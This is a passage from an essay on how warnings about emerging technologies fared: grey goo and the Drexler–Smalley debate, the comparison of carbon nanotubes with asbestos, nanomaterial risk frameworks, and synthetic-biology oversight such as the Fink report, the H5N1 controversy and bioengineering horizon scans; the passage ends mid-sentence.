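The model's Earth starts at 281 kelvin. At 285 kelvin, it can shed about 10¹⁶ extra watts, so the last doubling takes about 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or 20 months. The table gives the result for other temperatures and for machines that waste a thousandth as much energy.

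| Surface temperature | Last doubling at 100 megajoules per kilogram | Last doubling at 0.1 megajoules per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| 4 degrees warmer | About 20 months | About 14 hours |
| 19 degrees warmer | About 4 months | About 3 hours |
| Water boils | About 2 weeks | About 20 minutes |

Replicators therefore cannot be both fast and hard to notice. Freitas thought that climate scientists would detect four degrees of warming immediately, and that 20 months was plenty of time to respond. That figure is too short, because by his own rule the period in which heat limits growth lasts about twice as long as the last doubling, or roughly three years. Much slower machines would give off little heat, but they would have to consume biomass faster than it regrows, which he estimated at 0.4 to 10 per cent a year.

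The right-hand column is the weak point. Drexler thought that 0.1 megajoules per kilogram might be achievable in theory. Freitas knew of no design that could do it, and noted that plants use about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix. His choice of 100 megajoules per kilogram is sensible for an early machine, but a bounding calculation would have used Drexler's figure, and the result would no longer be reassuring. Freitas's limit covers the replicators he thought likely, but not every replicator that physics allows.

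Freitas also considered solar-powered replicators that would take carbon from the air and would not need to consume living things. If they spread freely, they could block out the sun in about two days, with only three and a half hours between a 1 per cent dimming and darkness. He suggested that sensitive dust monitors might detect them sooner, and that defenders could sweep them up with nets carried by other nanorobots. The first version of the net would take a day to filter the atmosphere, assuming the defenders had equally advanced machines ready to launch from a million sites.

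Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, a post to a futurist mailing list, thanked Freitas for "hard numbers" but had several concerns about his paper. Someone replied that nations would have more conventional weapons made by nanotechnology long before anyone could attack the biosphere, so the paper would not show that a safe path existed even if it were correct.

Freitas recommended researching defences and watching the Earth's surface continuously with infrared satellites. He also wanted an immediate international moratorium on building "artificial life" in non-biological hardware, by which he meant replicators that forage for themselves.

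### Drexler and Smalley

Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at Rice University who worked on carbon nanotubes, thought Drexler's assemblers were impossible. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that a machine would need several "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction. Because the fingers would themselves be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit in the space and too sticky to let go of the atoms they held.

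Drexler answered in an open letter that he had never proposed such fingers. He wrote that his machines would position whole molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours, and that enzymes and ribosomes (the structures that build proteins in cells) already work without fingers. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced the full exchange to readers of *Chemical & Engineering News*.

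Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry. But he said that enzymes work in water and cannot make steel, silicon or most other materials used in modern technology. A replicator that depended on them would have the weaknesses of a living thing. He asked Drexler to describe any chemistry that could do the same without water. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, presented Smalley's remark about enzymes as a concession.

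Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and mechanical arms would bring molecules together at the right place and angle, and keep them away from anything else they might react with. Smalley thought this method would usually produce the wrong reaction, and that the list of reactions that worked reliably would be "very, very short". He ended by telling Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." Of 30 school essays he had recently read, nearly half assumed self-replicating nanobots were possible.

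The New Atlantis (2004) took Drexler's side, reporting that nobody had sustained a scientific case against his version of nanotechnology. This is weaker support than it sounds, because nobody had demonstrated that version either. Drexler and Smalley disagreed about how many reactions a mechanical arm could carry out reliably, which their letters could not settle. Smalley's argument did show the warning's main weakness. If replicators have to work in water with enzymes, the remaining danger is an engineered microbe, and the claim that machines would be tougher than life loses most of its support.

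### Manufacturing without free-living replicators

Drexler himself withdrew a different part of the warning in June 2004, when he and Chris Phoenix published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" in the journal *Nanotechnology*. According to the press release *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), they still held that runaway replicators were possible under the laws of physics, but they argued that manufacturers did not need them because machines that could not replicate on their own would be simpler and more efficient.

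Drexler had told Smalley about the alternative, a desktop factory full of tiny fixed machines. It could make the parts for a second factory, so capacity could still double repeatedly. But the machines would depend on the factory for their materials, power and instructions, so they could not escape and consume a forest. Ralph Merkle had proposed a similar safeguard in 1994, in which replicators would receive their instructions by broadcast from outside and could not run without them.

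The revision removed the main reason to expect grey goo from what *Engines of Creation* had called "a simple laboratory accident". Freitas had already judged in 2000 that an omnivorous replicator was very unlikely to arise by accident, because it would be very hard to design. Neither argument rules out someone building one on purpose. Drexler's physics had not changed in those 18 years. He had shown at most that free-living replicators were possible, but readers had assumed the technology would take that form.

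### "If" and "then"

By then philosophers were asking whether anyone should spend time on such possibilities. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, criticized arguments that begin with "if" and end with an urgent "then". An example is the argument that if molecular manufacturing arrives within 20 to 50 years, then society must prepare now for an age of abundance. Such arguments start with something that might happen and then treat it as on its way, without evidence that it is. Nordmann mainly criticized speculation about radically enhanced human beings, but *Against nanoethics*, a post on the blog Soft Machines, applies the objection to molecular nanotechnology.

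He complained that the reasoning is a sleight of hand, that it wastes scarce ethical concern on remote futures when present technologies need attention, and that questions about beings or societies utterly unlike our own may not make sense. He also distinguished what the laws of nature permit from what people can build. Exploratory engineering is open to this objection whenever a reader mistakes a feasible design for a forecast. He contrasted such reasoning with the discussion of global warming, where people first satisfied themselves that the trend was real and then discussed what to do.

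The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that the concern about speculation was a distraction. She argued that if ethicists waited until a technology was likely, scientists would have no guidance while choosing what to develop. She thought ethicists should put their effort where it would do the most good, and that a severe enough outcome can justify preparation even when it is very unlikely.

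If replicators had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 6.7 billion people alive in 2008, the expected toll would be 6,700 deaths, which is worth some effort to prevent. At one in a trillion, it would be less than a hundredth of a death. Roache is right that a low probability is no reason to ignore a catastrophe, but her test requires at least a rough probability, and exploratory engineering can't supply one. An opinion piece from the Oxford Martin School takes a middle position, that idealized technologies can yield theoretical knowledge but not practical recommendations. By that standard, it was reasonable for Freitas to publish his heat limit in 2000, but his call for an immediate moratorium was premature.

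### What the warning cost

Drexler's grey goo warning came early and is still untested, because nobody has built a free-living replicator of the kind he described. His "matter of days" was vague, but Freitas gave a mass, a replication time and a temperature, which engineers could check if they ever had such a machine. Whether the mechanism is right depends mostly on the chemistry that Drexler and Smalley argued about.

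The warning most clearly affected plans for machines that did not yet exist. Concern about grey goo helped motivate the Foresight Guidelines, voluntary rules for developers that require artificial replicators to be unable to replicate in an uncontrolled natural environment. Drexler and Phoenix then argued that manufacturers could do without such replicators. These precautions may prove valuable if anyone builds molecular factories, and they are very easy to adopt on paper.

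The warnings mainly harmed public debate. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, says that Joy's essay introduced many watchdog groups to these dangers, and that one of them, ETC, called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research, which governments did not impose. Drexler, who had raised the alarm himself, complained in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004) that the fears had hampered rational discussion and drawn attention away from more serious issues, such as strategic competition. Nordmann's point about scarce concern is similar. Smalley had feared that such talk would reduce public support for the whole field, which gave mainstream researchers a reason to distance themselves from Drexler's ideas.

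It is harder to show that grey goo crowded out work on nearer hazards. Nanotechnology companies were already selling products containing very small particles whose health effects were largely unknown. According to The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?*, the need to investigate those effects was the only nanotechnology policy issue on which a broad consensus was forming by 2007.

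## Nanomaterials and warnings by analogy, 1998–2015

Grey goo would require machines that nobody could build, but by the late 1990s laboratories were already making nanomaterials, which have structures about 1 to 100 nanometres across (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre). Carbon nanotubes soon caused concern. These are sheets of carbon atoms rolled into single or nested cylinders, some of them several tens of micrometres long (a micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre). They are very strong, and manufacturers wanted them for plastics, fabrics and electronics.

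In 1998 Robert Service asked in a *Science* news article whether nanotubes might be the next asbestos. Chemists could describe a nanotube atom by atom, but nobody knew how it would behave in a lung.

Service's question relied on analogy. An analyst works out which properties of a known hazard cause the harm, then checks whether the new thing shares them. Nanotubes look like asbestos fibres under a microscope, but that is weak evidence of danger unless there is also evidence that asbestos is dangerous because of its shape.

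### The fibre rule

Asbestos is a group of minerals that split into fine fibres. Breathing them in can cause lung scarring, lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the thin layer of cells that lines the chest and abdomen.

Donaldson, Murphy and colleagues (2010), in *Asbestos, carbon nanotubes and the pleural mesothelium*, summarize several decades of research in the rule that a fibre is dangerous if it is long, thin and durable. Its composition matters only because it affects how long the fibre lasts in the body.

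Thin fibres can get deep into the lungs even when they are more than 50 micrometres long, because a straight fibre lines up with the flow of air and travels like a compact particle about three times its width. Rats clear half of a deposit of short fibres in about 60 days. But macrophages, the cells that engulf and remove foreign particles, cannot close around a fibre longer than about 15 micrometres, and their failed attempts inflame the tissue. Durable long fibres stay in the lungs, while those that dissolve easily may break into pieces short enough to remove.

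Donaldson and his co-authors also proposed a hypothesis to explain the damage to the lining. Some inhaled particles reach the narrow space between the lungs and the chest wall. Fluid carries the short ones out through pores in the lining, but long fibres get stuck at the pores. Nobody yet knew how the particles reached that space.

The evidence that length matters is strong. In one experiment, rats spent their lives breathing either long fibres of amosite, a type of asbestos, or an equal mass of the same fibres ground short. The long fibres caused many tumours and much scarring, while the short ones caused almost none. But Jaurand, Renier and Daubriac (2009), in *Mesothelioma*, caution that scientists did not fully understand how asbestos causes disease, so the rule might have been incomplete.

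### The 2004 report

In July 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*, a report the British government had requested. The two academies thought most nanotechnology posed no new danger and focused on loose particles and tubes that people might inhale or that might escape into the environment. They wanted toxicologists to pay special attention to nanotubes because nanotubes resemble asbestos, although they noted that nanotubes tend to clump, which makes single fibres hard to inhale. Until there was better evidence, they wanted factories and laboratories to treat manufactured nanoparticles and nanotubes as hazardous, and regulators to treat them as new substances.

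Few people knew how much material this covered. In *Nanotechnology*, a chapter in the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*, Hansen, Maynard and colleagues cite one estimate of 900 tonnes of nanotubes produced worldwide in 2003 and another of 65 tonnes of nanotubes and fibres in 2006.

Toxicologists could use the fibre rule to turn Service's question into a prediction that long, straight nanotubes would harm the mesothelium as long asbestos fibres do, and that short or tangled ones would not.

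### The Edinburgh experiment

Craig Poland, Ken Donaldson and colleagues tested this prediction and published the results in *Nature Nanotechnology* in May 2008. National Geographic's *Carbon nanotubes could behave like asbestos* describes how they compared two long and two short nanotube samples with long and short asbestos fibres. They injected 50 micrograms of each material into the abdomens of mice, because the abdomen has the same kind of lining as the chest and is easier to reach. After one or seven days, they washed out the abdomen and measured the protein and white blood cells that indicate inflammation. They also looked for giant cells, which form when macrophages merge around something they can't remove, and for granulomas, which are clumps of immune cells and scar-like tissue.

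The long nanotubes caused as much inflammation as long asbestos, or more, and produced giant cells and granulomas. The short nanotubes and short asbestos caused no significant inflammation. These results are inconsistent with both the view that carbon is harmless in any shape and the view that all nanotubes are harmful. The team also injected water-soluble substances extracted from the nanotubes. These had little effect, which counts against the idea that leftover metal from manufacturing caused the harm.

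The experiment was small and short. Hansen and colleagues mention three mice, presumably in each group. *Toxicology of Nanomaterials*, a review published the following year, notes that the experiment did not show whether the inflammation would last or lead to mesothelioma. Because the nanotubes were injected, the experiment also did not test whether people could inhale enough long nanotubes to be harmed. In proportion to body weight, 50 micrograms in a 20-gram mouse is equivalent to 175 milligrams in a 70-kilogram person, all delivered at once to the tissue under study.

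### From inflammation to cancer

A Japanese team had reported mesothelioma in mice a few months earlier, but it had injected 3,000 micrograms into animals missing one copy of a gene that suppresses tumours. Critics questioned both the dose and the choice of mice. The team answered the criticism of the dose in *Dose-dependent mesothelioma induction by intraperitoneal administration of multi-wall carbon nanotubes* (Takagi, Hirose and colleagues, 2012), for which it injected groups of 20 of these mice with 300, 30 or 3 micrograms. Within a year, 19, 17 and 5 of them, respectively, had developed mesothelioma. A quarter of the mice got cancer at a thousandth of the original dose, though the experiment still used mice that were unusually prone to it.

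Another study fitted the rule: researchers injected rats with up to 20 milligrams of nanotubes shorter than 1 micrometre and saw no mesothelioma after two years.

The largest of these injection experiments was harder to fit to the rule. In *The carcinogenic effect of various multi-walled carbon nanotubes (MWCNTs) after intraperitoneal injection* (2014), Rittinghausen, Hackbarth and colleagues used 500 rats to test four types of nanotube at doses of one billion or five billion fibres. All four types caused mesothelioma, even the most curved, though it appeared earliest and most often with the straightest types, as the rule would suggest. The researchers warned that injection data like theirs could not be used for risk assessment.

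The length limits have also come down. According to *Carbon Nanotubes and Other Engineered Nanoparticles Induced Pathophysiology on Mesothelial Cells*, a 2018 review, later work found that macrophages fail with fibres longer than about 10 micrometres, and that fibres get stuck in the lining from about 5 micrometres. A manufacturer who had relied on the earlier 15-micrometre figure would have had to revise its hazard assessment.

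*Use of preclinical models for malignant pleural mesothelioma* cites an experiment in which 16 per cent of rats developed mesothelioma around the lungs or heart two years or more after researchers put nanotubes into their windpipes. In 2016 a Japanese team led by Tatsuya Kasai reported an experiment in which rats breathed one type of long nanotube, as workers would, for two years. The rats developed lung cancer, which asbestos also causes, so the analogy still held in part. They did not develop mesothelioma of the chest lining, the specific harm that had prompted the warning.

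### IARC classifies one nanotube

In October 2014 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, convened 21 experts in Lyon. They classified MWCNT-7, the long, fairly rigid nanotube in the Japanese experiments, as "possibly carcinogenic to humans". They had no data on cancer in people, but several studies had found that it caused mesothelioma in rats or mice. They found only limited evidence on two other types of similar size, and too little on the rest. They therefore classed every nanotube except MWCNT-7 as "not classifiable", which means there was not enough evidence to decide whether it causes cancer.

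The same experts were more willing to use analogy for silicon carbide whiskers, a durable substitute for asbestos. They had no human cancer data for the whiskers either, but a majority rated them "probably carcinogenic", one step higher than the animal evidence alone would have put them, because the whiskers physically resemble asbestos and another fibre known to cause cancer. Silicon carbide whiskers are fairly uniform, whereas "nanotube" covers long needles, short rods and tangled balls, and the experts declined to generalize from one kind of nanotube to the others.

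Rittinghausen's results on four types of nanotube appeared about three weeks after the classification. IARC classifies hazards, not risks, so its rating does not measure how likely a worker is to fall ill. The absence of human cases in 2014 was weak evidence of safety, because mesothelioma usually appears decades after a person inhales asbestos.

### Graphite, soot or asbestos

The fibre rule was one of several comparisons available. BioWorld reported in 2008 that nanotubes were lightly regulated because people presumed anything made of carbon was harmless. Other toxicologists compared nanomaterials with ultrafine particles, such as those in diesel exhaust. In experiments published in 1990, titanium dioxide and aluminium oxide particles 20 to 30 nanometres across inflamed rats' lungs far more than larger particles did.

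| Familiar material | Property that matters | Implication for nanotubes |
|---|---|---|
| Graphite | Chemical composition | Little danger beyond that of ordinary dust |
| Ultrafine particles | Small size and large surface area | All kinds may inflame the lungs |
| Asbestos | Length, thinness and durability | Long ones may cause mesothelioma; short ones probably will not |

These comparisons lead to very different safety limits. The US legal limit for synthetic graphite in workplace air is 5 milligrams of fine dust per cubic metre. The nanotubes in Takagi's study contained about 330,000 fibres per microgram, so air at the graphite limit could hold about 1,700 fibres per cubic centimetre. The US limit for asbestos is 0.1 fibres per cubic centimetre. An employer could therefore comply with the graphite limit while workers breathed about 17,000 times as many fibres as the asbestos limit allows.

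Companies disagreed about which comparison applied. Hansen and colleagues report that firms preparing to register nanotubes under REACH, the European Union's chemicals law, split into two groups. One treated nanotubes as new substances, while the other, which included Bayer and Arkema, treated them as bulk graphite.

Reasoning by analogy also misses hazards that do not resemble the familiar one. By 2011 nanoscale silver, which kills bacteria, was the most common nanomaterial in an inventory of 1,317 consumer products. It can harm freshwater algae at concentrations of a few micrograms per litre, at least partly because it releases silver ions. The fibre rule does not cover this hazard because it applies only to fibres in the lungs.

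### The Nano Risk Framework

Companies could not wait for someone to test every material. Hansen and colleagues cite a claim that there could be 50,000 varieties of single-walled nanotube alone, and the National Research Council's *A Research Strategy for Environmental, Health, and Safety Aspects of Engineered Nanomaterials* (2012) calls assessment of one material at a time impractical. In June 2007 the campaign group Environmental Defense and the chemical company DuPont published the Nano Risk Framework, a procedure for deciding what to do with incomplete data. It has six steps:

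1. Describe the material and its intended use.
2. Profile its properties, hazards and possible exposures from manufacture to disposal.
3. Evaluate the risks and identify the missing data.
4. Choose ways to manage the risks.
5. Decide whether to proceed, and record the reasons.
6. Review the decision as new information arrives.

Where data are missing, the team makes a reasonable worst-case assumption or borrows data from a better-known material. If nobody has tested whether a powder damages lungs, for example, the team can assume that it does and enclose the process. It can drop that assumption later if it pays for a test that finds no damage, which gives companies a reason to test. But borrowing data again raises the problem of choosing a comparison, and the team can assume the worst only about harms it has thought of.

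The controls also depend on how people use the material. Donaldson told Chemistry World (*Mouse study confirms long straight nanofibres could pose a health risk*) that even hammering a tennis racket made with nanotubes would probably be safe, because the plastic holds them in place. Workers who handled the loose powder would need protection.

The one good example of the Framework affecting a decision comes from DuPont, which had considered using nanoparticles of metallic iron to clean up pollution. Instrument Business Outlook's *Nanotechnology* reported in 2007 that the company had applied the Framework, found that it lacked information about some of the risks, and put off testing until it had more data. But DuPont had helped write the Framework and had an interest in showing that it worked. It might also have waited anyway, because the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering had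 recommended against releasing nanoparticles for clean-up in 2004. A coalition of labour and environmental groups rejected the draft Framework in April 2007, partly because it was voluntary.

### Anticipatory governance

David Guston and Daniel Sarewitz of Arizona State University wanted to involve people other than a company's own risk assessors. In 2002 they proposed studying a technology's social effects while researchers were still developing it. This approach grew into anticipatory governance, which Guston's nanotechnology centre at the university put into practice from 2005. Anticipatory governance was partly a response to Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology is easiest to change before anyone can foresee its harms.

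The approach has three parts. In foresight, researchers write several plausible futures and check them with scientists, without predicting which will happen. Engagement means asking the public what they think of these futures while there is still time to act on their views. In integration, social scientists work inside laboratories and question researchers about choices as they make them.

Guston's refusal to predict partly answers Nordmann's complaint that people treat mere possibilities as if they were already on the way. But for its largest public exercise, in 2008, the centre asked 74 people at six sites to discuss human enhancement, the kind of speculation Nordmann had criticized.

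The best evidence of an effect comes from integration. Erik Fisher, who later joined the centre, spent almost three years in an engineering laboratory in Colorado and reported that his regular questions led researchers to change some of their experiments and safety practices. The changes were real but small, and Fisher was assessing his own work. It is hard to find a commercial product that a company altered or withdrew because of anticipatory governance. Its supporters might reply that they aimed to build a general ability to respond, but success at that is hard to judge.

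### The 2004 concerns in hindsight

Service published the asbestos warning early, seven years after a paper by the physicist Sumio Iijima had made nanotubes a major research subject and before many people worked with them. Service's question was too vague to be wrong, but the prediction about long and short nanotubes was specific enough that the Edinburgh experiment could have refuted it. However, Anthony Seaton, a specialist in occupational lung disease, helped write both the 2004 report and the 2008 paper, and Andrew Maynard co-wrote the 2008 paper and the *Late lessons* chapter. The results from Japan and Germany matter more because other teams produced them.

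Animal experiments largely support the proposed mechanism, but the prediction of harm to people remains untested. Zhang, Wu and colleagues conclude in *Carbon Nanotubes* (2021) that nanotubes act on cells through the same pathways as asbestos, and they identify MWCNT-7 as the greatest concern. Barbarino and Giordano write in *Assessment of the Carcinogenicity of Carbon Nanotubes in the Respiratory System* (2021) that the danger is still under intense study.

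The 2004 report's wider concern about loose nanoparticles also had some basis. In 2011 the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) judged ultrafine titanium dioxide a potential cause of cancer in workers who inhale it, after a study found lung tumours in rats. NIOSH attributed the effect mainly to the particles' size and surface area, so the comparison with ultrafine particles was more useful in this case than the one with asbestos.

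Regulators responded slowly. Britain asked companies to report their nanomaterials voluntarily and received 13 submissions in two years, while 31 organisations reported to a similar American scheme. US law required the Environmental Protection Agency to show that a material might pose an unreasonable risk before it could demand the tests that would reveal such a risk. The agency did introduce rules requiring notice of significant new uses of some nanotubes. The European Union ended REACH's exemption for carbon and graphite in 2008, though Hansen and colleagues say this was the only amendment by the time they wrote.

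Workplace guidance changed more. In 2007, before the Edinburgh results, the British Standards Institution suggested a limit for fibrous nanomaterials of 0.01 fibres per cubic centimetre, derived from asbestos rules. In 2013 NIOSH recommended a limit for nanotubes of 1 microgram per cubic metre, 5,000 times lower than the legal limit for graphite dust. It based this limit on inflammation and scarring in animals' lungs, so by then regulators could use direct evidence instead of an analogy.

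The warning may also have put people off harmless materials. Maynard worried in 2008 that the stigma of asbestos could damage the whole market for nanotubes. In 2019 the Swedish group ChemSec put all carbon nanotubes on its list of chemicals that companies should replace. Bengt Fadeel and Kostas Kostarelos, who study the safety and medical uses of nanomaterials, objected in *Nature Nanotechnology* that the evidence did not justify treating carbon nanotubes as a single substance.

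## Synthetic biology: lists of concern, horizon scans and ranked capabilities, 2001–2025

The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 and the toxicologists who tested nanotubes worried about accidents. In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. US officials thought the sender was most likely an American microbiologist who had obtained the bacterium from a culture collection. According to *Securing Life Sciences Research in an Age of Terrorism*, in Issues in Science and Technology, this raised doubts about whether dangerous organisms were secure and whether scientists could be trusted.

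Biologists were also learning to make DNA from scratch and to design organisms instead of only moving genes between them, work that became known as synthetic biology. A hazard analysis now had to cover the people who might use an organism as well as the organism itself. Fault trees use failure rates for things that go wrong by chance, but there is no such rate for deliberate attacks, and an attacker will look for the weakest barrier. Analysts therefore wrote threat models, which describe step by step how a given actor could cause a given harm.

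### Seven experiments of concern

Early in 2001, Australian researchers trying to make mice infertile reported that they had accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed even some vaccinated mice. Their paper was one of the cases behind the National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink report after the committee's chairman, the geneticist Gerald Fink. The report described how someone might steal a dangerous organism from a laboratory or use published results to make a new one, and physical security can block only the theft.

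For the second, the committee drew up a list of seven "experiments of concern". A researcher would need approval for work that would:

1. show how to make a vaccine ineffective
2. make a pathogen resistant to useful drugs
3. make a pathogen more harmful, or a harmless microbe harmful
4. help a pathogen spread more easily
5. change which species it can infect
6. help it escape diagnosis or detection
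7. help someone turn an organism or toxin into a weapon.

The local committees that already oversaw recombinant DNA at about 400 American institutions would review the proposals. The National Research Council preferred this to banning whole areas of research, and wanted better communication between scientists and the government.

The list works like the checklists engineers use in preliminary hazard analysis, except that its entries are results rather than dangerous materials. Reviewers can use it without estimating how likely an attack is, but they have to foresee what the experiment will produce, and the mousepox team would have answered "no" to all seven questions beforehand.

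### The list meets a flu virus

By 2011 the bird flu virus H5N1 had killed more than half of the nearly 600 people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. That year teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, both with American government funding, produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, the animals flu researchers usually use as a model for humans.

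The Fink committee had described this kind of experiment seven years earlier, in the fourth item on its list, but the US government never made the review the committee proposed compulsory. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, set up on the committee's advice, considered the work only after both teams had submitted papers to journals. In December 2011 the board recommended, for the first time, that journals leave out details of an experiment. Flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work, but it lasted a year. In March 2012 the board reversed its position and supported publishing revised versions of the papers, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both had appeared by June.

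Everyone on the board agreed that the work belonged on the list, but they disagreed about what to do next. They could not use the list to decide, because it did not specify how much extra transmissibility was too much or how to weigh it against what the research might reveal about pandemics.

The dispute finally led the US government to put the list to use. In the week of the board's vote, it told its agencies to review the research they funded, using seven similar classes but only for 15 named pathogens and toxins. In 2014 it extended the duty to universities and other institutions. One of the seven classes, re-creating extinct pathogens, was not on the Fink list. US government scientists had done this in 2005, when they rebuilt the 1918 pandemic flu virus.

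The Federation of American Scientists' *Module 1.0*, an introduction to biosecurity, calls the Fink report the most influential document on the subject since the attacks of 2001. In July 2026 the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibited federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes an organism more harmful in specified ways. Clemson University's summary of the policy, *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), lists seven outcomes, most of which resemble items on the Fink report's 2004 list. The Fink committee used its list to choose which experiments to discuss. A false alarm does more harm under the new policy, because a harmless experiment that fits the description may lose its funding instead of waiting for a committee meeting.

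### The Gryphon study

In October 2014, after several accidents at its own laboratories, the US government paused new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The National Institutes of Health then hired a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to compare the risks and benefits.

Scientists were already arguing about the inputs to such a calculation. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, started from the record of American high-containment laboratories, where about two workers had become infected per 1,000 laboratory-years. They put the chance that one infection with a new, transmissible flu virus would spread widely at 5 to 60 per cent. The chance of a pandemic from one laboratory in one year is then between

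0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001 and 0.002 × 0.6 = 0.0012

or very roughly one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. If the pandemic killed 20 million people, near the bottom of their range, even the lower probability would mean an average of 2,000 deaths for every year that a laboratory did the work.

Fouchier replied in 2015 that a national average did not apply to his laboratory, which had extra barriers and vaccinated staff. He calculated that an infection there would spread to other people less than once in 33 billion years. The two sides' estimates differed by a factor of at least three million. Fouchier's objection to the national average was reasonable, but his estimate assumes that several precautions would fail independently, the same weakness as in the reactor estimates of the 1960s.

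Gryphon's 2016 report, about 1,000 pages long, mostly compared each modified virus with its natural relative. This was sensible because the unknown accident rate affects both and largely cancels out. Gryphon found that most gain-of-function work added little to the danger of handling the natural virus, but a few kinds, such as making certain viruses more transmissible, could add a lot. However, a ratio alone does not show the absolute risk. A tenfold increase might take the risk from one in 10 million to one in a million, or from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000.

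Gryphon needed to know how often laboratory workers make mistakes, but it found so little data that it borrowed error rates from other industries. Critics could reasonably doubt whether those rates applied. Gryphon calculated the risk of accidents, but it scored the risk of deliberate misuse more roughly and described the benefits in words, so nobody could subtract the risks from the benefits.

The study still influenced policy. The biosecurity board used it in May 2016 when it recommended extra oversight for only a small part of gain-of-function research. In December 2017 the government ended the pause and began reviewing that part before funding it. The disagreement about the accident rate remains unresolved. The COVID-19 pandemic would be the most obvious test, but nobody has established whether it began in a laboratory.

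### How a horizon scan works

Lists and risk calculations both start from kinds of experiment that somebody already has in mind. In a horizon scan, experts propose, score and shortlist emerging issues. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, 2017) reported a scan by 27 specialists from Britain and the United States, including Eric Drexler and Gryphon's Rocco Casagrande.

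Each participant submitted two to five issues. To keep these comparable in scope, the organisers circulated an example at five levels of detail. "Dual-use research" (research that people could use for good or harm) was too broad, and a single conference about it was too narrow. Merging duplicates left 70 issues, and participants scored each from 1 to 1,000 for plausibility, novelty and possible effect on society over about 20 years.

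Some people give higher marks than others, so the organisers converted the marks to Z scores:

Z = (mark − that person's average mark) ÷ that person's standard deviation

A mark of 700 from a participant whose marks average 600 with a standard deviation of 100 becomes a Z score of 1, as does a mark of 500 from a participant whose marks average 300 with a standard deviation of 200. The organisers averaged these scores, let participants keep issues about to drop out, and took 34 issues to a workshop in Cambridge in November 2016. Two or three people, mostly not experts in the topic, had looked into each issue beforehand. After the discussion, everyone scored the issues again in private, and the group settled on 20.

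The figures in Wintle and colleagues suggest that agreement among participants in the first round was weak, although the paper calls it substantial. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.15, and the median correlation between two participants' rankings was about 0.11. Even this much agreement is very unlikely to be due to chance, but two participants typically put the issues in largely different orders. The final scores were so close that the group decided not to rank the 20 issues.

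Kemp, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, repeated the exercise with 38 participants from more countries, and again ended with 20 issues. Both scans sorted their issues by when they would become most relevant. Some of these can now be checked:

| Issue | Scan | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human genome editing | 2017 | Within 5 years | A Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited twins in 2018 |
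| New kinds of gene drive, which spread a trait through a wild population | 2017 | Within 5 years | Nobody had released one in the wild by the end of 2025 |
| Rules on sharing the benefits of genetic data | 2017 | 5–10 years | Governments agreed on a system in 2022, and a fund opened in 2025 |
| Adaptable technologies against pandemics | 2017 | Over 10 years | mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 reached the public in 2020 |
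| Trouble with safety rules based on lists of species | 2017 | Over 10 years | The US government moved away from such lists in 2026 |
| Designing proteins by function | 2020 | Within 5 years | Protein design shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry |
| Replacement organs from pigs | 2020 | Over 10 years | Surgeons put a gene-edited pig heart into a patient in 2022 |

The table covers only issues whose outcomes are easy to identify, so it does not give a hit rate. Conservation scientists have scored an early scan in their own field more systematically. The table suggests that participants in the synthetic biology scans were better at picking subjects than at predicting their timing. They placed both the pandemic technologies and the pig organs more than ten years away, but each arrived within about three. The 2017 scan's examples of pandemic technologies were standardized flu vaccines and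 antibodies grown in plants, so it anticipated the need but mostly not the technologies that met it. It also praised Medicago, a Canadian company that made vaccines in plants. Canada approved Medicago's COVID-19 vaccine in 2022, and the owner closed the company a year later.

The item about lists of species was more precise. The 2017 group argued that a virus assembled from parts of several others has no obvious place on a list, and that danger depends on what an organism does, not what it is called. The policy of July 2026 follows the same reasoning. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes it as a move from a limited list of pathogens to an approach based on the possible consequences of research. Other people had made this argument for years, though, so the scan probably deserves little credit for the change.

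Horizon scans do well on the foresight tests of being early and cheap, but poorly on being specific enough to be proved wrong. Most entries name a subject and several things that might follow, and Wintle and colleagues concede that "relevance" is a fuzzy measure. It is also hard to find a decision that either scan changed.

A less obvious drawback of emphasising novelty is that a scan can leave out important dangers. The 2017 group dropped the danger from small malicious groups because it was already well known, and dropped xenobiology, the creation of life with unfamiliar chemistry, as too improbable or too far off. In December 2024 a group of scientists warned about one form of xenobiology, bacteria built from mirror-image molecules. The organisers had said that their 20 issues were not necessarily the most important, but a government that used the scan as a list of priorities would have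 missed both xenobiology and the danger from small malicious groups.

### Ranking capabilities by concern

The US Department of Defense wanted priorities, and asked the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, how worried it should be about synthetic biology. The National Academies' *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018) assessed capabilities, such as making an existing virus more dangerous, because a single tool is rarely a threat by itself. The committee judged each capability on four factors:

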